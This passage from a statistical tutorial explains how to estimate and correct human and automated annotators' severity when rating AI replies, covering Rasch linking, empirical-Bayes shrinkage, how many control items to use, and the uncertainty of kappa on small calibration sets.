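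A correction based on the share of yes answers can even go in the wrong direction. Chloe catches 80 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. When 20 per cent of replies have the fault, she flags 24 per cent, which is 4 points too many. When 50 per cent have it, she flags 0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 = 45 per cent, which is 5 points too few. Her habits haven't changed, but an offset from one set of replies would make her results on the other worse. With both rates, the analyst can recover the true share:

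**true share = (share of yes answers − false-yes rate) / (catch rate − false-yes rate)**

For Chloe this gives (0.24 − 0.10)/0.70 = 0.20 in one case and (0.45 − 0.10)/0.70 = 0.50 in the other.

If an expert has answered the same question for some replies, the analyst can count each annotator's errors directly. Without an expert, the analyst can use a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979:

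1. Start with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote on each reply.
2. Estimate each annotator's two error rates as if those guesses were right.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each reply has the fault, giving more weight to accurate annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana says a reply has the fault, and Ben and Chloe say it doesn't. If the reply has the fault, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.025 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.019. Since 20 per cent of replies have the fault, the chance that this one does is (0.2 × 0.108)/(0.2 × 0.108 + 0.8 × 0.019), or about 59 per cent. Ana's answer outweighs the other two because she makes few mistakes.

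The method assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If Ben and Chloe share a bad habit, such as looking only for the word "simple", their shared mistakes may look like accuracy. Ana's correct answers would then lower her estimated accuracy. Having only two annotators also gives the method little information, because nothing in their answers shows which of them is wrong when they disagree.

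For scales with more levels, the same approach needs a probability for every combination of true score and assigned score. A five-level scale needs 25 probabilities per annotator, 20 of which can vary freely. Patz and colleagues use a table of this kind in their model and suggest restricting each row to a single peak with an adjustable position and width.

A Rasch model can handle yes-or-no ratings with one severity per annotator, but it assumes that all annotators rank the replies on the same scale and differ only in how good a reply must be to pass. A stricter annotator is then less likely to pass any reply, good or bad. This suits two annotators who disagree about borderline cases, but not Ben, who misses obvious faults and also finds faults that aren't there.

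### Linking the annotators

All these comparisons depend on shared items. Suppose Ana and Chloe have rated one set of replies, and Ben and a fourth annotator, Dan, have rated another, with no reply in common. Ben and Dan's scores are a point lower on average. They may be stricter, or the replies they rated may be worse. If the analyst adds 1 to Ben's and Dan's severities and 1 to the quality of every reply they rated, all the predicted scores stay the same, so collecting more ratings with the same split can't show which explanation is right. A Rasch model has the same problem because it uses only the difference between quality and severity.

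Severity can still be separated from quality if we assume that both pairs rated replies of similar quality. If the developer assigned the replies at random, their average quality should be about equal, and the difference in scores is probably due to severity. In Zhang and Esposito's study, two reviewers of job interviews split each batch between them. Comparing their batch averages likewise assumes that each got recordings of similar quality, which would be false if one of them took the harder cases.

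One shared reply is enough to connect two groups, but the comparison may be imprecise. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1 point, a comparison based on one reply has a standard error of 1.41 points. With ten shared replies, it falls to 0.45. Annotators can also be connected through other people, as when Ana shares replies with Chloe and Chloe shares different ones with Ben, but each link adds error. A chain of three links, with ten shared replies each, has a standard error of 0.77.

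DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, compared ways of arranging the overlap between raters. When every piece of work got two ratings, the estimates were slightly more precise if each rater shared many pieces with two colleagues than if they shared one piece with each of many colleagues. When most work got only one rating, it was best for all the raters to score the same linking set, though this was less precise than rating everything twice.

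A common set is usually the practical choice for AI outputs. If ten annotators all rate the same 30 replies and divide another 970 among them, they make 1,270 ratings, compared with 2,000 if all 1,000 replies were rated twice. The shared replies should range from poor to excellent, because uniformly good replies show little about how an annotator rates bad ones.

### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

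Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used linking on a much larger scale to build the collection of about 50,000 social media comments mentioned earlier. They recruited more than 11,000 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each annotator could rate only a tiny fraction of the comments, and most comments were to get only four ratings. Averaging those four ratings would only halve the spread caused by differences in annotators' severity.

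*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes a reference set of 70 comments, ten for each of seven levels from supportive to genocidal. Each annotator received 26 comments, 6 of them from this set. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, assigned the other 20 by putting comments into groups of four that covered a range of predicted hatefulness. They gave each group to four annotators at random, so nobody saw only mild or only extreme comments.

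Each reference comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings, which fixes its position on the scale very precisely. An annotator's answers about six such comments can then show how strict that person is, even if they share no comments with most other annotators. The design doesn't rely on comparing annotators directly because two of them would share only about half a reference comment on average (6 × 6/70 = 0.51). Kennedy and colleagues checked that all the annotators and comments formed one connected network, in which the shortest path between any two points had at most six steps.

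The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the answers to ten questions about each comment. They merged answer levels that annotators had not used consistently, reducing the questions on violence and genocide from five levels to two. They also removed annotators whose mean square was below 0.37 or above 1.9, along with those who had worked too fast, had extreme severities or had failed other checks. This left 8,472 annotators, 76 per cent of the original number, and 39,565 comments.

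The estimated severities had a reliability of 0.94, meaning that 94 per cent of their variance reflected real differences between annotators and 6 per cent was estimation error. The typical error was about a quarter of the spread in severity (√(0.06/0.94) = 0.25). This reliability is high for annotators who rated only 26 comments each, but they answered up to ten questions about each comment. Patz and colleagues' objection suggests that the figure may be too high, because the answers overlap. For example, answers to the questions on violence and genocide had a correlation of 0.93.

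Kennedy and colleagues argue that removing severity makes agreement between annotators unnecessary as a measure of quality, because strict and lenient annotators should give different answers. Low agreement doesn't by itself make the corrected scores bad. But Sachdeva and colleagues report an alpha below 0.5 for every question before merging levels, and some of the disagreement may be about which comments are more hateful, which a severity correction doesn't remove. Agreement would therefore still be worth checking after correction.

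Once the reference comments have fixed positions, researchers can also use them to measure new annotators. Sachdeva and Boudol gave the 70 comments to nine language models, held the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, and estimated only the models' severities and thresholds. All nine were less severe than the median person, which on this scale means they were more likely to rate a comment as hateful. The most extreme, Llama 3.3 70B, had a severity of −1.27. Its odds of choosing a more hateful level over the one below were e^1.27, or about 3.6, times those of an annotator with a severity of zero.

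A single severity number describes these models only roughly. When Sachdeva and Boudol allowed severity to vary by question, it differed significantly from the model's overall severity in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. The models were especially likely to answer yes to the general question about hate speech, but generally less likely than expected to call a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal. About 88 per cent of both people and models called one comment about violence against disabled people violent, but 75 per cent of people also called it genocidal, compared with 11 per cent of models.

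Severity also depended on the questionnaire. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly more severe. Asking the questions one at a time instead of together changed MiniMax M2.5's severity estimate from −0.40 to −1.03. A developer who changes the questionnaire should therefore have annotators, human or automated, rate the calibration set again before applying the old corrections.

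## How many shared items are needed to estimate one annotator's severity?

The estimate of 1.5 for Ben's severity came from only four shared replies, and four different ones might have given 1 or 2. The number of shared replies needed depends on how noisy the scores are and how much annotators differ in severity. Even a rough estimate is useful if annotators differ a lot, but if they are almost equally strict, correcting scores with it can add more error than it removes.

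### The standard error of a severity estimate

Each shared item gives one difference between the reference rating and the annotator's score. That difference is the annotator's severity plus noise from both ratings, because an expert's score isn't exact either. If the two sources of noise are independent, their variances add up:

**σ² = variance of the annotator's noise + variance of the reference's noise**

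Suppose the annotator's noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 points and the expert's has one of 0.6. Then σ² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so single differences scatter around the true severity with a standard deviation of 1 point. The severity estimate is the average of n such differences, and the variance of an average of n independent values is σ²/n. Taking the square root gives:

**standard error = σ/√n**

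With σ = 1, the standard error is 0.32 points after 10 items, 0.22 after 20 and 0.10 after 100. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so an annotator with an estimated severity of 0.5 after 10 items could easily be no stricter than average.

A better reference reduces the number of items needed. Averaging four experts' scores would cut the reference's noise variance from 0.36 to 0.09 and σ² from 1 to 0.73, so 73 items would give the same precision as 100. But the experts would have to give 292 scores instead of 100. Since each annotator saves 27 ratings, this is worthwhile only if many annotators will rate the set.

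An expert's mistakes matter less when comparing annotators who rate the same items. If the expert scores one reply a point too low, Ana and Ben both look slightly more lenient, by the same amount, so the error in the difference between their estimated severities comes only from their own noise. With ten shared items, the standard error of that difference is √((0.64 + 0.64)/10) = 0.36, compared with 0.45 if they had rated separate sets of ten items.

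The formula assumes that the shared items resemble the annotator's other work and that a single offset describes the annotator's severity. Ten replies from the same conversation may provide less information than ten independent ones. Sunkavalli tested calibration sets of 10, 30 and 100 essays on automated judges and found that some judges' severity varied with essay quality. A single offset doesn't fit those judges, even with a larger calibration set.

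### When a correction starts to help

Let τ be the standard deviation of severity between annotators, and suppose their average severity is zero. Without a correction, the mean squared error from severity is τ². A full correction removes the severity but brings in the error of the estimate, which has a mean square of σ²/n. The correction therefore helps on average when:

**σ²/n < τ², or n > σ²/τ²**

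If τ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the break-even point is 1/0.25 = 4 items. With one item, the typical error after correction is 1 point, twice the 0.5-point error from leaving the scores alone. With 20 items, it is 0.22 points, less than half the error from leaving them alone.

The break-even point changes quickly with τ. An analyst would need one shared item to break even if τ were 1, but 100 if it were 0.1. The pairs of trained essay scorers in Sunkavalli's data differed so little in severity that correcting for the difference could take hundreds of shared essays and would achieve very little.

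Longford (1996), in *Adjustment for Reader Rating Behavior in the Test of Written English*, found the same limit in a real examination. Adjusting for differences between readers reduced the mean squared error for all essays except those graded by readers with small workloads. This result assumes that the organisers didn't send better essays to some readers than to others.

*Adjustments for rater effects in performance assessment* found in simulations that three kinds of correction consistently beat plain averaging, even when raters differed little in severity. The simulations had 50 or 100 candidates and left out half or three quarters of the ratings, so raters scored at least 12 candidates each on average. That would be well past the break-even point in the example above.

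A correction that helps on average can still hurt many individual annotators. With ten items, the mean squared error after a full correction is 0.1, so the correction increases the expected squared error for any annotator whose true severity is within 0.32 points of zero. If severities follow a normal distribution with τ = 0.5, that is 47 per cent of annotators. The average improves because the correction helps the harshest and most lenient annotators much more than it hurts those in the middle.

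The benefit of correcting severity also depends on how the developer uses the scores, and is small for a decision about one reply but large for a model's average. If annotator severity has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the annotator's noise has one of 0.8, the typical error of one uncorrected score is √(0.64 + 0.25) = 0.94, and even a perfect severity correction would reduce it only to 0.80. For the average of 100 scores from the same annotator, the noise shrinks to 0.08, so a perfect correction would reduce the error from 0.51 to 0.08.

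### Correcting by part of the estimate

An analyst with few shared items can correct by only part of the estimated severity. This is shrinkage, and it multiplies the estimate by a weight w between 0 and 1. The remaining error has two parts, a fraction w of the estimate's error and a fraction 1 − w of the true severity:

**mean squared error = w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²**

A larger w increases the first part and reduces the second. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ², and solving for w gives the best weight:

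**w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)**

If Ben averages 1.2 points below the reference on four items, w is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 and the analyst adds 0.6 to his scores. If he shows the same gap on 20 items, w is 0.83 and the analyst adds 1.0.

The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) for τ = 0.5 and σ = 1.

| Shared items | No correction | Full correction | Weight w | Correction with shrinkage |
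|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

If τ and σ are right, correcting with shrinkage reduces the error for any number of shared items. Even one item helps a little, because the analyst then corrects by only a fifth of the difference. Beyond about 50 items, shrinkage barely changes the correction.

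When the reference is an expert, the whole group may be stricter than the expert, so the analyst should shrink each estimate towards the group's average severity instead of zero. Suppose the annotators average 0.4 points below the expert, and Ben is 1.2 below on four items. With a weight of 0.5 on Ben's own data, his shrunken severity is 0.4 + 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.4) = 0.8. Shrinking towards zero would give 0.6 and leave part of the shared harshness in everyone's scores.

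Shrinkage under-corrects annotators who are truly unusual. If Ben's true severity is 1.2, adding 0.6 leaves his scores 0.6 too low. The smaller correction is still justified because most annotators who look that strict after four items are actually less strict.

### Estimating σ and τ from a pilot

An analyst doesn't know σ or τ in advance but can estimate both from a pilot. *Reliability of Essay Rating and Score Adjustment* (Longford, 1993) does this for essay readers with the method of moments, which sets the variances in the data equal to those the model predicts. The method doesn't require severities to follow a normal distribution.

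Suppose ten annotators each score ten replies that an expert has rated, with different replies for each annotator. The estimate of σ comes from how much each annotator's differences scatter around that annotator's own average. The spread of the ten severity estimates is larger than τ because it also contains estimation error, so the analyst subtracts that error:

**τ² = variance of the severity estimates − σ²/n**

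If σ is 1 and the severity estimates have a variance of 0.35, then τ² = 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 and τ = 0.5. If all ten annotators had rated the same replies, the expert's noise would have shifted all their estimates by the same amount and would not have added to their variance. The analyst would then subtract only the annotators' own noise variance, which is 0.64/10 in the example.

The number of annotators usually limits the precision of the τ² estimate most. With ten annotators and normally distributed severities, the standard error is about 0.35 × √(2/9) = 0.16. One standard error either side of τ² = 0.25 corresponds to values of τ from 0.3 to 0.64. In a smaller pilot, with five annotators and four items each, the formula has a 26 per cent chance of giving a negative τ² even when the true value is 0.25. Analysts usually replace a negative value with zero, which makes every weight zero, as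 if no annotator needed correcting.

Moderate mistakes in τ do little harm. With ten items, using a τ of 0.4 or 0.6 instead of the true 0.5 leaves the typical error at 0.27. Doubling τ to 1 raises the error to 0.29, and halving it to 0.25 raises it to 0.33, slightly worse than a full correction. With fewer than four items, doubling τ is worse than halving it. An analyst who is unsure of τ should therefore guess high when the number of shared items is well above the likely break-even point, and low when it is below that point.

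### PEBS: shrinkage tested on 1,394 people

In *PEBS* (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), Raj (2026) tested shrinkage on ratings of AI replies. "Empirical Bayes" means that the data determine how strongly to shrink. The main test used PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to language models and scored the replies from 0 to 100. Raj used scores from 1,394 people, each of whom had given between 6 and 144.

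These people held different conversations, so they had no common calibration set. The reference was instead the prediction of a reward model, a model trained to predict which replies people prefer. For each person, Raj fitted a line:

**score = slope × reward model's prediction + offset + noise**

The offset measures how generous the person is, and the slope measures how widely their scores spread. Raj shrank both towards the group's averages and used the results to predict scores that were not used in the fitting.

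| Method | Typical prediction error (points out of 100) | Change from one common line |
|---|---|---|
| One common line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| A separate line with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.6% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain from shrinkage was 7.6 to 9.4 per cent. Shrinking only the offsets gave a gain of 7.5 per cent and shrinking only the slopes gave 0.7 per cent, so most of the improvement came from correcting severity.

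The gain of 8.6 per cent is close to the most that a severity correction could have achieved. Raj estimated the variance of the offsets at 115.7, which makes τ about 10.8 points, and estimated σ, the standard deviation of the noise, at 23.5. Removing every difference in offset would reduce the error of a single score from about √(115.7 + 23.5²) = 25.8 to 23.5, or 9 per cent.

Raj also varied the number of scores used to fit each person's line. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 scores per person to match the common line. With shrinkage, they were better than the common line with 5 or more scores per person but worse with around 3. Raj therefore recommends using the common line until a person has given at least 5 scores.

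For a plain offset, the break-even formula gives 23.5²/115.7 = 4.8 scores. The separate lines probably needed 20 because each also had a slope to estimate, and a slope estimated from a few scores can be very inaccurate. Shrinkage's failure at 3 scores is more surprising, since with the right weights it should never do worse on average than no correction. Either the weights were wrong or the model's assumptions didn't hold. Fitting a slope and offset to three scores leaves very little information about noise.

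Shrinkage made predictions worse than the common line for 392 people, or 28.1 per cent. Many of them were probably close to average, with little severity to remove. Raj recommends checking the effect on annotators with unusual standards, especially if people from under-represented groups have given few scores, because shrinkage pulls their estimates strongly towards the average. But removing half of an unusually strict annotator's severity is still better than removing none.

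These results are a rough guide to shared items because they use a reward model as the reference. The reward model picked the reply people preferred in only 64 per cent of pairs from people it hadn't been trained on, and its errors are part of σ. A reference that reduced σ from 23.5 to 15 would lower the break-even point for an offset from five scores to two. If the reward model overrates the replies in someone's conversations, that person will also look stricter than they are.

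In harder tests, the gain fell to 7.6 per cent when Raj predicted people's later scores from their earlier ones, and to 5.9 per cent when he predicted scores for whole conversations left out of the fitting. On a second collection, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts and responses were, the gain was 9.7 per cent. There, however, shrinking only the offsets, which correct for severity, or only the slopes made predictions worse than using the common line.

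Raj also used σ, τ and the number of ratings to forecast the gain from the correction before applying it. The forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain on four collections, including PRISM. On MultiPref, where people gave preferences on a five-point scale, the forecast was 18 per cent and the actual gain was 0.5 per cent. A developer with a short scale should test the correction on ratings held back from the pilot before relying on these formulas.

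### Yes-or-no criteria

For a yes-or-no question, the analyst needs the annotator's catch rate and false-yes rate instead of a severity. Ana caught 18 of the 20 replies that really called the user's task easy, a catch rate of 0.90. The simplest 95 per cent interval, 0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/20), runs from 0.77 to 1.03, but a rate can't exceed 1. Wilson's method works better for small samples and stays between 0 and 1. It gives an interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.97.

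This range matters when the analyst corrects a model's results. Suppose Ana flags 20 per cent of a model's replies and has a false-yes rate of 2.5 per cent. With a catch rate of 0.90, the corrected share is (0.20 − 0.025)/(0.90 − 0.025) = 20 per cent. A catch rate of 0.97 would give 19 per cent, and 0.70 would give 26 per cent. Uncertainty in the false-yes rate widens the range of corrected shares further.

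Only replies with the fault provide information about the catch rate. If 5 per cent of replies have it, a random set of 30 will contain one or two on average and has a 21 per cent chance of containing none. Finding 20 would take about 400 random replies. To estimate a catch rate of 0.90 to within 0.05, the analyst would need about 140 replies with the fault, which would take about 2,800 random replies to find.

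The developer can have an expert choose 20 replies with the fault and 20 without. If well chosen, these 40 replies give as much information about the catch rate as 400 random ones. But the expert may pick obvious cases. If all 20 faulty replies contain "It's really quite simple", Ana may catch every one and still miss "anyone could do this" in her other work. The developer can avoid this by taking the faulty replies from a larger random sample that the expert has read in full, although this takes longer.

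### Rules of thumb for Rasch estimates

The many-facet Rasch model measures severity in logits, and the standard error depends on how predictable the answers are. If p is the probability of a yes, Linacre (1993), in *Rasch-based Generalizability Theory*, gives a formula that for yes-or-no answers becomes:

**standard error = 1/√(n × p(1 − p))**

An answer is most informative when yes and no are equally likely. The standard error is then 2/√n. If the probability of a yes is 0.87 or 0.13, the standard error is about 3/√n, so the analyst needs more than twice as many answers for the same precision.

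*Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability* (Linacre, 1994) turns these formulas into rules. About 30 answers are enough to place an estimate within 1 logit of its stable value with 95 per cent confidence, and about 100 are enough to place it within half a logit. Linacre suggests 250 for high-stakes uses. Another rule is to have at least 8 correct and 8 incorrect answers, which for annotators would mean at least 8 yeses and 8 noes. If 5 per cent of replies have a fault, it would take about 160 random replies to get 8 yeses.

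Linacre wrote these rules for test questions and the people who answer them, but severity enters the Rasch equation the same way difficulty does. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* likewise recommends 30 observations for each element in the model, including each annotator, and at least 10 uses of each score level. In *Missing and sparse data considerations*, Linacre accepts fewer uses of each level when the only aim is to give annotators feedback.

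An estimate within 1 logit may still be too rough to use as a correction. If severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the correction breaks even, removing as much error as it adds, at between 4/0.25 = 16 and 9/0.25 = 36 yes-or-no answers, depending on how predictable the answers are. Thirty answers could therefore leave the scores no better than before. If the standard deviation is 1 logit, 4 to 9 answers are enough to break even.

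These rules refer to the number of answers, so five checklist questions about six replies count as 30. Answers about the same reply may overlap, however, and so provide less information than 30 independent ones. Ratings with more levels provide more information. By Linacre's approximation, one rating on a five-level scale provides about as much as four yes-or-no answers, so eight ratings would provide about as much as 32.

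Linacre's formula for the reliability of severity estimates, τ²/(τ² + standard error²), is the same as the formula for the shrinkage weight, so an analyst can use a reported reliability of 0.82 as a weight of 0.82. An analyst can also use the reliability to work out how many items a project needs. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the reliability was 0.94 after 26 comments, which implies a break-even point of fewer than two comments (26 × 0.06/0.94 = 1.7), or somewhat more if overlapping answers inflated the reliability.

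### Experiments with very small linking sets

Some studies suggest that fewer items are enough. *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit* (Wind and Jones, 2018) used simulations of large assessments in which annotators shared little work. When the linking set (the shared items) shrank, estimates of candidates' quality changed little, and estimates of annotators' severity were quite robust but more sensitive to the set's size. In the simulations in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* (Yeates, McCray and colleagues, 2022), estimates from 3, 6 and 8 linking performances correlated at 0.99 to 1.0 with one another.

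Severity estimates can be rough even when estimates of quality are almost perfectly correlated, if candidates differ in quality much more than annotators differ in severity. Simulated annotators also follow the model used to analyse them, apart from any misfit the researchers build in.

Yeates and colleagues found much less stability in a real examination. Eight groups of examiners each assessed different medical students. To link the groups, 73 of the examiners also scored four filmed performances each, and the researchers used those scores in a Rasch model to adjust the results of 113 students. They then deleted some of the video scores and recalculated each student's adjustment.

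Adjustments based on three videos per examiner had a median rank correlation of 0.93 with those based on all four. With two videos it was 0.85, and with one it was 0.52. These correlations are inflated because the smaller sets were part of the full set. Adjustments based on two pairs with no videos in common had a median correlation of only 0.58.

Each group had about nine participating examiners, so two videos gave around 18 scores per group, but many of the adjustments still changed with the choice of videos. With a single video, the correlation with the full set ranged from 0.36 to 0.91, depending on the video. A developer with only a few shared replies can run a similar check by splitting them in half, estimating everyone's severity from each half, and comparing the estimates.

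### How much of an annotator's time to spend on shared items

Time spent on shared items is time not spent rating new outputs. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, whose 2013 paper asks "How Many Control Questions are Enough?", worked out the best split for a project where each annotator can rate ℓ items in total. Of these, k are control items with known answers, and the rest are new items that r annotators each rate. If the analyst estimates severity from the control items alone, then for each new item:

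**mean squared error = (σ²/r) × (1 + 1/k)**

The 1 in the brackets is the noise in each new score, and the 1/k is the error in the annotator's severity estimate. Averaging over r annotators reduces both. More control items make 1/k smaller but leave fewer ratings for new items, which makes r smaller. The best k is approximately √ℓ.

For an annotator with time for 100 ratings, the exact formula gives 9 as the best number of control items. Any number from 4 to 20 keeps the mean squared error within 8 per cent of the minimum, but using 1 or 50 raises it by about two thirds. If the analyst also wants to estimate how noisy each annotator is, the best number rises to about 15.

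This rule minimizes the error on each item, so it can give too few control items when a developer wants a model's average. Suppose one annotator rates all the outputs. Averaging more new scores reduces their noise, but it doesn't reduce the error in the severity estimate, which affects every score equally. The variance of the corrected average is σ²/k + σ²/(100 − k), which is lowest when k is 50. With σ = 1, the standard error is 0.20 with 50 control items and 0.33 with 10. Fifty control items is a lot for one batch, and rating fewer outputs gives a less representative sample of the model's work, but the developer can reuse the severity estimate for later batches if the annotator's severity stays the same.

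Liu and colleagues also studied joint estimation, which uses control items together with overlaps on new items, like those used to find that Ben was stricter than Chloe. If a project has equal numbers of annotators and new items, the best number of control items is about ℓ, the number of ratings per annotator, divided by the square root of the number of new items. With 400 annotators, 400 new items and 100 ratings per annotator, that is 5. In very large projects it falls to 1, because the overlaps show how annotators differ and the control item is needed only to set the zero point.

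Joint estimation depends more on the statistical model being right. When Liu and colleagues simulated annotators with different biases but analysed the scores with a model that assumed no bias, joint estimation needed almost half of all ratings to be control items and still did worse than using the control items alone.

They also tested the rules on two real sets of estimates. When 386 people predicted the point differences in American football games, the best number of control items closely matched the theory. When 155 students guessed the prices of household products, the best number was higher than predicted, but following the rule reduced accuracy only slightly. All the students guessed too low on average, so comparing them with one another could not have revealed the error.

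### Numbers for common purposes

Except in rows about yes-or-no answers, the numbers below assume τ = 0.5 and σ = 1, with noise of 0.8 from the annotator and 0.6 from the expert. The number of shared items needed for a given precision is proportional to σ², so doubling σ quadruples it.

| Purpose | Shared items per annotator | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models when each annotator rates the same outputs or prompts for all of them | 0 | A constant severity cancels |
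| Spot an annotator who is 1.5 points too strict | 5 | The gap is more than three standard errors |
| Correct a model's average, with shrinkage | 5 to 10 | Typical severity error falls from 0.50 to about 0.33 or 0.27 |
| Correct a model's average, without shrinkage | 20 | Typical severity error falls to 0.22 |
| Correct an annotator's spread as well as severity | More than 20 | Separate lines without shrinkage only broke even at 20 in Raj's test |
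| Compare two models that different annotators rated | 55, the same for both annotators | Severity adds an error of up to about 0.3 points, with 95% confidence |
| Measure one annotator's severity precisely | 100 | Within about 0.2 points, with 95% confidence |
| Estimate a catch rate roughly | 20 with the fault | An observed 0.90 has an interval of 0.70 to 0.97 |
| Estimate a catch rate precisely | 140 with the fault | An observed 0.90 is accurate to about 0.05 either way |
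| Estimate severity in a Rasch model from yes-or-no answers | 30 answers | Within about 1 logit, with 95% confidence |

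## What can a small calibration set not establish?

A correction based on ten shared replies can improve an annotator's scores on average and still be quite inaccurate for that annotator. Ten replies are also weak evidence about whether two people agree, or whether a single number describes someone's severity.

### An error in every later score

With σ = 1 and 10 shared items, the severity estimate has a standard error of 0.32 points, so its 95 per cent interval extends about 0.6 points either way. Suppose the analyst estimates Ben's severity at 0.5 when it is really 0.1. The correction then adds 0.4 points too many to every later reply he rates, whether he rates 50 or 5,000.

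For the average of m new replies, n shared items and annotator noise with variance s²:

**error variance = σ²/n + s²/m**

Rating more replies reduces only the second term. With ten shared items and Ben's noise variance of 0.64:

| New replies | Error from noise | Error from calibration | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

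An analyst who puts the corrected scores into the ordinary standard error formula leaves out the calibration error. For 1,000 scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, that formula gives a margin of ±0.06 points, about a tenth of the true one.

Adding annotators helps less when they all share the same calibration items, because the expert's noise on those items enters every annotator's correction. Suppose ten annotators rate the same ten replies and then divide the remaining work equally. The annotators' own noise adds an error of 0.8/√100 = 0.08 to the overall average, and the expert's noise adds 0.6/√10 = 0.19, for a combined standard error of 0.21. If each annotator had a separate set of ten replies, the standard error would be 0.10, but the expert would have to score 100 replies.

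Yes-or-no criteria have the same limit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the interval around a model's true share of correct responses when an automated judge labels all the responses and people check a few. If the judge labels an unlimited number, the interval's length depends only on the size of the human-checked set. In one example, the judge recognises 90 per cent of correct responses and 70 per cent of incorrect ones, and it labels 30 per cent of all responses correct. About 200 checked responses then give an interval shorter than 0.1. This is an easy case, because the corrected share is 0 and the interval can't extend below that. If the judge labelled half of the responses correct, the formula would require nearly 900 checked responses.

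### How uncertain is kappa?

Suppose Ana and Ben give the same yes-or-no answer on 24 of 30 replies, and each says yes to half of them. Agreement is 0.80, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. If p is the observed agreement, an approximate standard error is:

**standard error of kappa = √(p(1 − p)/n) / (1 − chance agreement)**

The standard error of kappa is 0.073/0.50 = 0.146, so the 95 per cent interval is about 0.3 to 0.9. On Landis and Koch's scale, the true agreement could be anything from fair to almost perfect. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 250 replies.

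A rare label makes the uncertainty much larger, because the formula divides by a smaller number. If agreement is 0.90 and chance agreement is 0.82, as when few replies call the task easy, 30 replies give a kappa of 0.44 with a margin of about ±0.6. The approximation is crude here, but 30 replies are clearly not enough.

Even a calibration set of 60 can be too small to show how closely a model's ratings agree with people's. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots offer useful help that the user hasn't asked for. GPT-5.4 marked each reply as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. People marked 60 of the replies in the same way, and 45 received enough ratings for a majority verdict. GPT-5.4's weighted kappa with these verdicts was 0.59, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.79. That is good evidence that its agreement with people is better than chance, but not that the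 agreement is high.

Kappa for the benchmark's three kinds of help ranged from 0.40 to 0.79, but each kind had only 13 to 18 usable replies, and the widest interval went from 0 to 0.84. Harfi and colleagues sensibly treat the ranking of the three kinds as rough, and they calculate no kappas for the five individual models, which had 7 to 11 replies each.

The paper's claim about severity is less cautious. It describes the 16 disagreements as balanced, although people were more lenient than the judge in 11 and harsher in 5. On a scale from 0 to 1, with a partial pass counted as half a point, people gave an average of 0.67 and the judge 0.57. The difference of 0.10 has an interval from about −0.01 to 0.21, so the judge may have no bias, or it may score replies about 0.2 points too low on average.

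### Five items and ten items

Teams often check that annotators are ready to start by having them score a few items. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *EduIllustrate*, a study of illustrated explanations that language models wrote for school science and mathematics problems. Twenty raters trained together and then scored five explanations on seven qualities. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.60, which the researchers took as confirmation that the raters could begin.

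In the main round, the same people scored 30 other explanations. Alpha was 0.84 for logical coherence but only 0.30 for visual consistency and 0.32 for diagram layout, even though the training had focused on those two visual qualities. The paper doesn't make clear whether the pilot figure combined all seven qualities or applied to each one separately. A combined figure could have hidden low agreement on some qualities, since the seven alphas in the main round average 0.61, which would also have passed. If the raters did reach 0.60 on every quality, five explanations were too few to predict their agreement on the next 30.

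The pilot could still have revealed a rater who was using the scale in reverse. But its 100 scores for each quality consisted of twenty scores for each of five explanations, so they are informative mainly about those five explanations.

A very low figure from a tiny set is just as hard to interpret. Agaram Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Hierarchical Online Prompt Mutation with Dual-Loop Feedback for Guardrailed Evidence Document Generation*, describe an eBay system that summarises the evidence in disputes between buyers and sellers. Seven analysts gave 61 ratings to ten cases. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.03, about what chance would produce. Yet the three pairs of analysts who agreed most had weighted kappas of 0.57, 0.65 and 0.73.

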